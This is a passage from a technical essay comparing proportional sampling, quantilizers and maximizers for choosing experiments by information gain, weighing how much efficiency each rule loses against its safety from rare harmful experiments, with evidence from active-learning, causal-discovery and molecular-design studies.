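The table compares several rules on the example menu. The last column gives the information from a quantilizer whose q is set so that it picks the extreme experiment with the same probability as that row's rule.

| Rule | Chance of the extreme experiment | Expected bits | Bits from a quantilizer with the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
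| Exponent 1 (proportional) | 0.95% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Exponent 2 | 7.5% | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Exponent 4 | 58% | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Raising the exponent to 4 recovers most of the information, but 0.58 of the 0.77 bit comes from the extreme experiment. If a guardrail blocked that experiment, exponent 4 would yield 0.45 bit and the proportional sampler only 0.12 bit. A careful human gets 0.5 bit by running one of the good experiments. So exponent 4 is dangerous if the guardrail fails, but if it works, the randomness of proportional sampling mostly wastes experiments.

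Suppose a lab has one yes-or-no question and wants to remove at least 0.9 bit of its uncertainty. If the lab keeps using the original scores, the Bhattacharyya bound, a standard bound on the remaining uncertainty, shows that 5 good experiments, 24 proportional draws or 30 uniform draws are enough. Over 24 draws, the proportional sampler has a 21% chance of running the extreme experiment at least once.

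### Why a quantilizer gets more for the same guarantee

The proportional sampler is 9.5 times as likely as a uniform draw to pick the extreme experiment, and the ratio is no higher for any other experiment. A quantilizer capped at the same ratio samples from about the top 105 of the 1,000 experiments. It yields 0.147 bit per draw, so it improves on a uniform draw by nearly twice as much as the proportional sampler does. Both rules run the extreme experiment 0.95% of the time.

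The quantilizer's optimality theorem predicts this result, because the best sampler under a cap raises every top candidate to that cap. The proportional sampler does this only for the extreme experiment. It makes each good experiment 4.8 times as likely as a uniform draw does, although the guarantee would allow 9.5, and puts the remaining probability on ordinary experiments.

The quantilizer is worse than the proportional sampler in two respects. If the hidden harm is in the 10 good experiments, the quantilizer causes twice as much harm. It also moves further from the base overall. The proportional sampler's chi-squared divergence from the base is 0.22. The quantilizer's is 0.81 if it splits its remaining places evenly among the 989 tied ordinary experiments, and about 8.5 if it always keeps the same 94 of them.

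The proportional sampler is the best rule if the limit is on chi-squared divergence instead of the largest ratio. Russo proved that imitating successes gives the largest improvement possible within a chi-squared limit set by the data. *f-Divergence constrained policy improvement* (2018) found that a chi-squared limit leads to weights that increase linearly with an action's advantage, whereas a Kullback–Leibler limit leads to exponential weights. For small changes, all the divergence limits it studied lead to approximately linear weights. So a designer who wants only a small departure from the base, measured by one of these divergences, has a reason to use something like proportional sampling.

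For rare catastrophes, however, a cap on the ratio gives much stronger protection. Suppose the base takes a certain action once in a million draws. A ratio cap of 10 allows that action a probability of at most 1 in 100,000. A chi-squared limit of 1 allows about 1 in 1,000, and a Kullback–Leibler limit of 1 nat allows nearly 1 in 10. Russo proved that, in general, the allowed probability shrinks with the square root of the base probability under a chi-squared limit and far more slowly under a Kullback–Leibler limit. A lab worried about one disastrous experiment would therefore choose the ratio cap, which means using the quantilizer.

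### Diminishing returns in a batch

The comparison so far covers single draws, but labs often choose a whole batch of experiments before seeing any results. In that case, the highest-scoring candidates may all provide the same information.

Running the microbiologist's dye test once gives 0.53 bit. A second run adds 0.21 bit and a third adds 0.12, for a total of 0.86 bit. Scoring each run separately at 0.53 bit would give a total of 1.59 bits, although the question contains only 1 bit of uncertainty. Kirsch and Gal (2021) point out in *PowerEvaluationBALD* that the sum of the individual scores is an upper bound on the information in a batch, and that a batch of the highest-scoring experiments tends to contain near-duplicates.

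Suppose a lab has ten yes-or-no questions, with both answers to each equally likely, and many near-identical tests for each question. Tests for the first question are right 90% of the time and yield 0.53 bit each, while the rest are right 85% of the time and yield 0.39 bit each. The ten highest-scoring tests all address the first question and together yield just under 1 bit. Running one test per question yields 4.0 bits. Ten tests drawn in proportion to information gain yield about 3.3 bits, because they usually cover six or seven of the questions.

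Ten uniform draws would also yield about 3.3 bits because the scores are so similar. The improvement over choosing the ten highest-scoring experiments therefore comes from spreading the draws, and sampling in proportion to the score adds almost nothing.

Kirsch and colleagues observed this effect while training an image classifier, choosing one image at a time for labeling. After about 50 labels, the ranking within the initial top 1% of images had partly reversed, so the images that had looked most informative were now among the least informative in that group. The effect was weaker when they began with 120 labeled images instead of 20, which suggests that choosing a batch by current scores does less damage later in a project.

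### What greedy selection guarantees

A maximizer can avoid repetition by rescoring the candidates after each choice. This *greedy* method repeatedly adds the experiment that contributes the most new information given those already chosen. In the ten-question example, it chooses one test per question and gets the full 4.0 bits.

The method works well because information gain is usually *submodular*, meaning it has diminishing returns. *A brief note on submodular optimization* (Alexanderian, 2025) explains submodularity in terms of experiments. A lab gains no more from adding an experiment to a set than from adding it to a smaller set inside that one. Information gain has this property when the results are independent once the true hypothesis is known. The new information from a result is then the uncertainty about that result minus its noise. Earlier results can reduce the uncertainty, but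 they leave the noise unchanged.

Finding the best batch by checking every possibility is hopeless, since there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 experiments from 1,000. The greedy method needs only about 10,000 scores, and its batch always has at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the information in the best batch. Alexanderian gives the proof, which goes back to 1978:

1. Suppose the best batch has k experiments. Adding all of them to the current batch would close the whole gap between the current batch and the best one.
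2. Because of diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least that gap, so at least one of them would close 1/k of it.
3. The greedy choice is at least as good as that one, so each step leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of the gap.
4. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best batch's information, which is never more than 1/e.

*Submodularity of the expected information gain in infinite-dimensional linear inverse problems* (Alexanderian and Maio, 2026) proved that the guarantee still holds when the unknown is a whole function, such as the temperature at every point in a room. The result covers linear models with normally distributed uncertainty and uncorrelated measurement errors.

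The guarantee can fail when errors are correlated. In Alexanderian's three-sensor example, the second sensor adds 0.66 nats of information when only the first is running, but 0.78 nats when the third is also running, because the second and third share some of their error.

A control run shows why this matters for proportional sampling. Suppose an instrument drifts by an unknown amount, and the drift varies as much as the drug effect that a lab wants to measure. A run with the drug gives 0.5 bits about the effect. A control run without the drug gives 0 bits, because it measures only the drift. If the variance of the measurement noise is a hundredth of the drift's, the two runs together give 2.8 bits. A proportional sampler that scores each experiment on its own would never choose the control. The greedy method would choose it right after the drug run, when it adds 2.3 bits.

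### Taking the best of a random subset

*Lazier Than Lazy Greedy* (Mirzasoleiman, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2014) proposed a greedy method that draws a fresh random subset of candidates at each step and adds the best experiment in it, instead of looking at every candidate. With n candidates and a batch of k experiments, a subset of (n/k) × ln(1/ε) candidates is large enough to guarantee, on average, at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the best batch's information. At the start, a subset of this size contains a member of the best batch with probability at least 1 − ε. Each member is equally likely to be drawn, so when the subset contains one, the step does at least as well on average as adding a random member of the best batch.

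For a batch of 10 from the example menu and ε = 0.1, each subset has 231 candidates. The theorem guarantees 53%, and the proof gives 59%. The method computes about 2,300 scores instead of 10,000.

The random method keeps nearly all of the greedy guarantee only if its subsets are large enough to include the best experiments, and the extreme experiment is one of those. This result is therefore weak support for random sampling as a safety measure. If every experiment on the menu answers a separate question, the method picks the extreme experiment whenever it appears in a subset. With ten subsets of 231 experiments each, the method picks it 93% of the time. With subsets of 10, the method picks it about 10% of the time, but the guarantee falls to 9%.

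Proportional sampling has a similar trade-off. The table again assumes that every experiment on the menu answers a separate question, so their information adds up, and that the lab never repeats an experiment.

| Batch size | Best possible batch | Proportional draws | Share of the best | Chance that the batch includes the extreme experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.13 bit | 13% | 0.95% |
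| 10 | 5.5 bits | 1.3 bits | 23% | 9% |
| 100 | 14.9 bits | 12.2 bits | 82% | 64% |

The loss shrinks in larger batches because the best experiments run out, so even the best possible batch of 100 consists mostly of ordinary ones. A uniform draw of 100 would yield 10.5 bits, or 70% of what the best batch would yield.

### Errors in the scores

Wrong scores reduce the maximizer's advantage further. In the earlier case, for example, an estimator scores one ordinary experiment at 2 bits instead of 0.1.

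| Rule | Expected bits with correct scores | Expected bits with one wrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional sampler | 0.128 | 0.127 |
| Exponent 2 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Exponent 4 | 0.77 | 0.16 |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Maximizer | 1 | 0.1 |

A single scoring error makes the maximizer worse than proportional sampling. The error also removes most of the benefit of exponent 4, because the wrongly scored experiment gets 90% of the draws. The 1% quantilizer loses little, because that experiment is only one of the ten it samples from.

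Russo describes a similar pattern in which more selection first helps and then hurts. In one example with 100 options, one reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 are gambles that average 0.5, usually giving a reward close to 0 or close to 1. If any reward above 0.8 counts as a success, the reliable option succeeds about 92% of the time and a typical gamble about 30%, so imitating the successes favors the reliable option. If the threshold is 0.99, the reliable option succeeds only 1.5% of the time and a typical gamble 6%, so imitation favors the gambles.

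If the estimates of information gain are exact, randomizing can't increase the expected information, because an average is never higher than its largest term. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* chooses a probability distribution over experiments anyway, because its estimates are biased and noisy. It gives a lower bound on the true gain that holds with high probability, and such bounds require a distribution over experiments. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from a distribution fixed in advance, which favors a softmax over sampling in exact proportion to information gain.

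The same paper also protects against a wrong model by assuming that the true process could be the worst one within a set distance of the model. The best response is to update less strongly, by raising each result's probability under a hypothesis to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of ½, a glow in the dye test would raise the probability of the puncture explanation from 50% to 75% instead of 90%. This makes the scores more cautious, but it isn't a reason on its own to choose experiments at random.

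### Hypotheses missing from the model

When the true explanation isn't among the hypotheses, spreading the experiments out can help more. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, tested this by fitting a straight line to the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x². Over the range from 0 to 4, for example, the most informative places to measure a line are the two ends, where this curve equals 1. A lab that measures only there concludes that x has no effect, although the true value rises to 3 in the middle. Its line has a mean squared error of 2.1 over the whole range, compared with 0.36 for a line fitted to many evenly spread measurements.

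Tang and colleagues proved an upper bound on this kind of error that grows in proportion to the largest ratio between how often a case matters in practice and how often the lab samples it. If every experiment on the example menu matters equally, the ratio is 1.05 for the proportional sampler, 1.3 for exponent 2 and 17 for exponent 4. It is infinite for the maximizer and the 1% quantilizer because they never run most of the menu, so the bound doesn't limit their error. The proportional sampler has an advantage here because it also runs less informative experiments. But covering the menu evenly isn't the only thing that matters, since the rule that predicted best in two of the paper's three tests also had the least representative data.

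Proportional sampling also misses some of the experiments that would reveal a wrong model. If the antibiotic actually kills bacteria by damaging their DNA, neither of the microbiologist's two explanations is right. Both predict that a test for DNA damage will find nothing, so the test scores zero and neither the maximizer nor the proportional sampler ever runs it. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) warns that standard optimal design can waste resources when the model is wrong, and proposes scores that account for the model's limits.

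A simpler remedy is to draw some experiments without using the scores. Suppose a lab draws uniformly from the example menu 91% of the time and uses the 1% quantilizer otherwise. This mixture runs the extreme experiment 0.95% of the time, as often as the proportional sampler does, but gains 0.143 bit per experiment compared with the proportional sampler's 0.128. The mixture's ratio in Tang and colleagues' bound is 1.09, nearly as low as the proportional sampler's, and it would sometimes run the DNA test.

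## What have experiments found about the loss of efficiency?

Studies have mostly found that sampling loses little or no efficiency compared with maximizing. When a program chooses many experiments at once, sampling often does better than taking the highest-scoring ones. But many of these results depend on raising the information gain to a power well above 1 before sampling, or on keeping the best of several draws, and both bring back much of the pressure toward extreme experiments.

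Most of the evidence comes from *active learning*, in which a program decides which examples people should label, so that a model can learn from few labels. Each request for a label works like an experiment, where the label is the result and the hypotheses are the versions of the model that fit the labels collected so far. The usual score for a request, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), is the expected information gain about which version is right.

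### Choosing images to label

The closest test of the proportional sampler is a 2021 study by Kirsch and colleagues. Their method, PowerBALD, draws a batch of images with probability proportional to the BALD score raised to a power β, and never draws the same image twice. They compared it with three other methods. Top-K takes the K highest-scoring images. BatchBALD, from 2019, uses the greedy method described earlier. BADGE, from 2020, uses clustering to find images that are uncertain and differ from one another.

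One test used a collection of handwritten digits in which every image appeared four times with slight random noise, because real collections often contain near-duplicates. Copies have almost the same score, so a top-K batch of 10 could contain as few as three different images. With β at 1, sampling clearly beat top-K and BADGE over five runs and came close to BatchBALD, which it beat once β was tuned to 8.

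The methods in this test used different batch sizes. Sampling and top-K chose 10 images at a time, and BADGE chose 20, the size at which it did best. BatchBALD chose only 5, because larger batches required too much computation. The smaller batches probably helped BatchBALD, since it could update its scores twice as often as the sampler.

A second test used 500,000 traffic-camera images, with batches of 100, β set to 1 and three runs. Sampling did about as well as BADGE, slightly better than top-K and much better than a uniform draw.

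On the example menu, the proportional sampler gains only 22% more information than a uniform draw, because the many ordinary experiments are still somewhat informative. A large collection of photographs is probably more lopsided. Suppose 10% of the images would yield 0.5 bit each, and the rest, which the model already recognizes, would yield 0.01 bit. A proportional draw then picks a useful image 85% of the time and yields 0.43 bit on average, compared with 0.06 bit for a uniform draw and 0.5 bit for the maximizer. Proportional sampling loses little information compared with maximizing when useful experiments are common and useless ones score close to zero.

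Sampling also takes almost no computation. The table gives the time each method needed to choose a batch from 10,000 images, excluding training time.

| Batch size | Top-K | Sampling | BADGE | BatchBALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 9 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 100 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 82 seconds | 1.5 hours |
| 500 | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 7 minutes | 8.3 hours |

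This speed matters when a person can label an example in a few seconds. It matters much less to a lab whose experiments take months, as Kirsch and colleagues say some do, because that lab can easily spend eight hours on computing. For such a lab, the important difference between the methods is how much it learns per experiment.

Sampling also did significantly better than both top-K and a uniform draw on a task outside computer vision, which was to estimate how much a health program helped different infants. The experiment used partly simulated data, with 10 new records per batch and 400 runs. On a related synthetic dataset, results improved as β rose to about 5, then got worse as the sampler began to behave like top-K.

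Another test supports the idea that sampling softens the effect of a bad score. The task was to recognize characters, some of them covered by shapes. The score was the model's total uncertainty, which is high for a covered character even though labeling it teaches the model little. Top-K therefore kept choosing covered characters. Sampling corrected most of the problem, though BADGE still did better. When the score was BALD, which ignores this kind of noise, sampling and top-K did about equally well.

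Kirsch and colleagues also measured the effect of using out-of-date scores. When they froze the scores after 20 labels, then until about 40 labels the model performed as well as one that updated its scores after every label, but after that it did worse. When they froze the scores after 120 labels, the next 50 choices were as good as choices made with updated scores.

All these tests involve choosing experiments in batches, where top-K has a known weakness. A lab that runs one experiment at a time and rescores after each result doesn't have this problem, so it has less to gain from sampling.

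### Does an exponent of 1 work in practice?

Kirsch and colleagues recommend β = 1 as the default. It was the best value, or close to it, in almost every case on the traffic images and the character tasks. They argue that people can rarely tune β in practice, because trying each value would use up labels.

Other work has mostly used higher exponents. In the earlier 2021 report that introduced PowerBALD, Kirsch and Gal used exponents from about 5 to 8. On a dataset with two copies of each digit, their samplers beat BatchBALD and matched a batch method that needs more computation. They also noticed that top-K did better when its scores came from fewer simulations. Noisier scores shuffle the ranking, which has much the same effect as sampling.

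*Active Learning with Task-Driven Representations for Messy Pools* (2025) used PowerBALD's sampling rule because it takes little compute and performs about as well as more sophisticated methods. It set the exponent β to 4 for batches of 10 and to 8 for batches of 100. On the example menu, a sampler with an exponent of 8 picks the extreme experiment in 96% of draws. Results like these are evidence that a nearly maximizing sampler is efficient, but they provide little evidence about a proportional one.

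Hu and Mussmann (2025), in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*, found that adding random noise to the scores, as PowerBALD does, worked less well unless they tuned the amount of noise. Like Kirsch and colleagues, they consider this tuning impractical.

Their alternative avoids near-duplicates without sampling the experiments. It builds a batch one example at a time, makes up plausible labels for the examples already in the batch, updates the model as if those labels were real, and rescores the remaining examples. It repeats this with several sets of made-up labels and averages the scores.

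Hu and Mussmann tested a careful way of maximizing information gain on 11 collections of images, text and tables, with three label budgets. With a score that measures information about the cases the model will face, it did better than every other Bayesian batch method they tried. It also needs more computing, perhaps a hundred times as much as top-K. In 2021, sampling looked about as good as the best batch methods, but careful maximizing now seems to do better, at least for a team that has enough computing power and doesn't tune β.

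A sampler that matches BatchBALD may still fall well short of the best possible batch, because BatchBALD can itself choose a poor one. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives a toy example in which BatchBALD puts both points of a two-point batch in the same place because it treats noise in the data as uncertainty about the model.

### When the budget is very small

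Most laboratories run far fewer experiments than the number of images labeled in these tests. *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (Zhao, Jiang and Chen, 2024) tested seven popular methods, including BALD and BADGE, with few labels. In each of five runs, an image classifier started with 10 labels from a collection of 50,000 images and received 10 more in each of 50 rounds. Almost none of the methods beat choosing images at random while the total was below 500 labels, and none did so reliably below 100.

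When the scores are this poor, the proportional sampler is no less efficient than a maximizer, but there is also no reason to prefer it to a uniform draw. These experiments are only loosely comparable to lab work, because a neural network trained on ten photographs has learned almost nothing, while a chemist starts with a great deal of theory and can score experiments sensibly from the beginning.

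Zhao and colleagues later designed a score that estimates how much each new label would reduce the model's errors, and it beat the existing methods on seven benchmarks. So choosing well with few labels is possible, but it takes a better score than BALD. Their batch version also uses random sampling instead of taking the top-ranked examples.

### Sampling whole batches with a GFlowNet

PowerBALD scores each example separately. *BatchGFN* (Malik, Lahlou and colleagues, 2023) trained a GFlowNet to build a batch one example at a time, with a reward based on the information the whole batch provides together.

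The problems were very small. The main task was to fit a curve with one input and one output, starting from 10 measured points and choosing 10 more from a pool of 2,000. Tests on even smaller problems, where every possible batch could be listed, confirmed that the GFlowNet drew batches roughly in proportion to the reward.

Malik and colleagues set the reward to e raised to the information divided by a temperature T. With T at 0.01, a value they used for the larger task, a batch with 0.1 nat (0.14 bit) more information than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be sampled. Lowering T raised the information in the sampled batches until it matched BatchBALD's, but very low values made training unstable. In the active-learning test, they also drew 20 batches and kept the one with the highest reward. Over five runs, this did as well as BatchBALD and significantly better than top-K or random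 choice.

Plain proportional sampling of whole batches would probably have done little better than chance, because the total information in ten experiments varies less, relative to its average, than the information in one. If every experiment in the example menu answers a separate question, drawing whole batches of 10 in proportion to their total information yields only about 2% more information than a uniform draw, while drawing experiments one by one yields 22% more. Drawing whole batches is also safer, since about 1.8% of them include the extreme experiment, compared with 9% of batches drawn one experiment at a time. Malik and colleagues gained efficiency by favoring high-information batches more strongly than plain proportional sampling does.

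BatchGFN's speed advantage over BatchBALD was also modest, at about 10% per batch, because BatchBALD could use an exact formula for the information in this simple problem. The researchers expect a much larger gain on problems where BatchBALD must rely on simulation. However, the GFlowNet needs more training whenever new results change the scores. The researchers greatly reduced the number of training steps needed at that point by training the GFlowNet in advance on results that the current model generated for the next batch. They describe this advance training as early work that still needs testing on larger pools and more complicated data.

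### Working out what causes what

Experiments on causal networks resemble laboratory science more than image labeling does. In *Interventions, Where and How?*, Tigas and colleagues (2022) simulated networks of up to 50 variables, such as genes that switch one another on and off. The program had to work out which variables affect which others by setting one variable to a chosen value and observing the rest. It scored each possible experiment by its expected information gain about the network.

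One experiment compared the greedy method with a sampler that drew a batch with probabilities from a softmax of the information gain. Across 100 runs, the networks estimated by the two methods would lead to very similar numbers of wrong conclusions about cause and effect. The greedy method took 285 seconds to choose a batch, and the sampler took 24 seconds. A third method, which repeated the single best intervention for the whole batch, did much worse than both.

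Sampling also improved an older method that scores interventions differently. That method was slow to find the true network on its own, but with sampled batches it found the network up to four times faster and performed nearly as well as the new method.

The list of options matters as much for safety as the sampling does. For each variable, a program searched for the most informative value, and every value it tried went on the list. The sampler then drew from this list, so a maximizer had already shaped the options. In the drug trial, a search like this would soon concentrate on doses near the maximum, so most draws would be large doses. The protection against extreme values came from the fixed range to which Tigas and colleagues restricted the search. They gave limits on drug dosage as a reason to set such a range.

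They also tested other ways to choose the values. Picking values from the observed data did worse than always using zero, and searching for the most informative value beat both. They attribute this to the model already being fairly certain about what happens at common values. This fits the earlier argument that information gain favors unusual settings, although zero is not an extreme setting in their simulations.

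The benefit over random choice was less consistent on simulated 50-gene networks modeled on real cells, where each experiment switched off one gene. With batches of 10 and six runs, the sampler did better than random choice overall, but the difference was clear only on some networks, including two based on *E. coli*. Tigas and colleagues call random choice competitive. A 2021 method that chooses interventions at random may therefore be hard to improve on when every experiment is equally strong.

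### Designing sequences and molecules

GFlowNets have a longer record in molecular design, where the reward is a molecule's likely usefulness rather than how much testing it would teach. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, used one to propose batches of sequences, scored them with a simulated lab test, updated the model of usefulness and repeated. The reward also included a bonus for sequences whose predicted usefulness was uncertain, so information played a small part.

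One task was to design peptides (short proteins) that kill microbes, in ten rounds of 1,000 sequences. Another was to find DNA sequences eight letters long that bind to a human protein, and the last was to design a glowing protein 237 letters long, each in one round of 128 sequences. The table compares the GFlowNet with a reinforcement learning method, a Bayesian optimization method and a method that makes cautious changes to known sequences. Diversity is the average distance between the chosen sequences, and novelty is the distance from each to the nearest known one.

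| Task and measure | GFlowNet | Reinforcement learning | Bayesian optimization | Cautious changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides: usefulness | 0.932 | 0.938 | no usable result | 0.761 |
| Peptides: diversity | 22.3 | 12.1 | no usable result | 19.4 |
| Peptides: novelty | 28.4 | 9.3 | no usable result | 26.5 |
| DNA: usefulness | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| DNA: diversity | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
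| DNA: novelty | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Glowing protein: usefulness | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

The GFlowNet's peptides were as useful as those from reinforcement learning, to within the margin of error, and were nearly twice as varied and three times as novel. The Bayesian method produced nonsense peptides made almost entirely of two amino acids. On the DNA task, the GFlowNet found the most useful sequences, though they were less varied than those from reinforcement learning.

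The peptide scores describe only the best 100 sequences from all the rounds. A lab that made all of the thousands of proposed peptides would also pay for the mediocre ones. Making them all suits an early screening test that can handle thousands of peptides at once, but it would be expensive for animal trials.

The GFlowNet did poorly on the glowing protein task. Jain and colleagues corrected these results after publication, when they found that the results were sensitive to how training started. All the known sequences were variants of a single protein, so the model that predicted usefulness gave high scores to some sequences that don't glow. The methods that did well stayed close to known proteins, and Kim and colleagues' GFlowNet later did the same.

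Removing the bonus for uncertainty lowered the usefulness of the GFlowNet's peptides from 0.932 to 0.909 and their diversity from 22.3 to 16.4. This indirectly supports rewarding information, although no method in the study sampled by information gain alone.

Later work has been less favorable on efficiency. *Generative Molecular Design with Steerable and Granular Synthesizability Control* (2025) compared its own molecule designer with several GFlowNets and concluded that GFlowNets produce varied molecules but can need to score more molecules to find good ones. Its own designer was most efficient at the most exploitative setting tested. Some of the GFlowNet studies scored between 100,000 and 300,000 molecules, which is easy with a fast scoring model. If each score took a one-minute simulation, 300,000 of them would take about 208 days on one machine.

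*SyntheMol-RL* (Swanson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a close relative of the GFlowNet in the laboratory, using it to choose antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus* from among 46 billion molecules that chemists can easily make. The system assembles a molecule from purchasable pieces and picks each combination with probability proportional to its predicted value. The researchers made 79 of the designs, and 13 strongly inhibited the bacteria. One of them stopped a wound infection in mice.

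In the same project, an earlier system that always chose the option with the highest value (including a bonus for rarely tried options) produced no strong antibiotics, while screening existing molecules with a predictive model produced two. Sampling probably wasn't the main reason the new system did better, because it also learns that similar pieces tend to behave similarly, which the old one couldn't do. Two versions of the new system both sampled, but one produced 2 strong antibiotics and the other 11, so other design choices clearly mattered a lot.

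Swanson and colleagues also sample differently from a GFlowNet, using the average predicted score of the molecules that a choice leads to instead of the total. In the earlier example with two doors, a GFlowNet picks each door half the time, but a sampler that uses averages picks the door to the single valuable room 99% of the time. Sampling at each step can therefore produce results close to those of maximizing, even with an exponent of 1.

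A more direct test would use a system that chooses its own experiments, runs them and revises its theories. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) report that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems. But they call the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal", which leaves little basis for comparing selection rules in real laboratories. According to Hu and Mussmann, the vast majority of Bayesian active-learning methods also don't plan ahead, choosing each batch as if it were the last.

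### Measuring cost and harm together

None of these tests includes a harmful option. A badly chosen image wastes a label, and switching off a gene in a simulation hurts nobody. Even in the antibiotic project, people decided which designs to make. The tests therefore measure how much efficiency sampling loses, but not the safety it is supposed to provide. Researchers also have a reason to raise the exponent, since doing so can improve the results and nothing the tests measure gets worse when the choices become more extreme.

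The simulated gene networks would be a good starting point for an experiment that measures both, because the score there is already information gain and both greedy and sampled versions exist. Researchers would add harms that the score ignores, and would plant several kinds of harmful experiment among the candidates:

- Some would set a gene so far outside its normal range that the simulated cell dies soon afterward, having first revealed a lot about the network.
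- Others would disturb the instrument, so that the model expects precise readings and gets worthless ones.
- The rest would be dull but harmful. A maximizer would avoid these, but a proportional sampler would sometimes pick them.

The researchers would then compare the maximizer, the proportional sampler, higher exponents, a quantilizer with the same largest selection ratio, and the best of 20 proposals. They should also include a maximizer restricted to a fixed range of settings, since most labs already limit risk that way. Each rule would run with and without a guardrail that misses a known share of the harmful experiments. For each, they would record the estimated network's accuracy after a fixed number of experiments, how many harmful experiments the rule ran, and how soon it ran the first one, which matters most when the harm can't be undone.

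Harmful choices are rare, so the test needs many draws. At the example menu's 0.95% risk per draw, researchers would need about 5,000 draws from each rule to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the proportional sampler from a rule half as risky. At the speeds Tigas and colleagues report, choosing 5,000 experiments in batches of 10 would take roughly three and a half hours by sampling and 40 hours by the greedy method, plus the time to update the model after each batch.

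One group should tune each rule for accuracy without knowing which experiments are harmful, and a second group should count the harm. A lab under pressure for results would probably choose its exponent this way, so the test would measure how much of the sampler's mildness remains after tuning. The researchers should also vary the share of harmful candidates from one in a thousand to one in two, and run the test on two menus of experiments, one modeled on published protocols and one containing every combination of settings. If the earlier calculations are right, the sampler should look safe on the first menu and do little good on the second.
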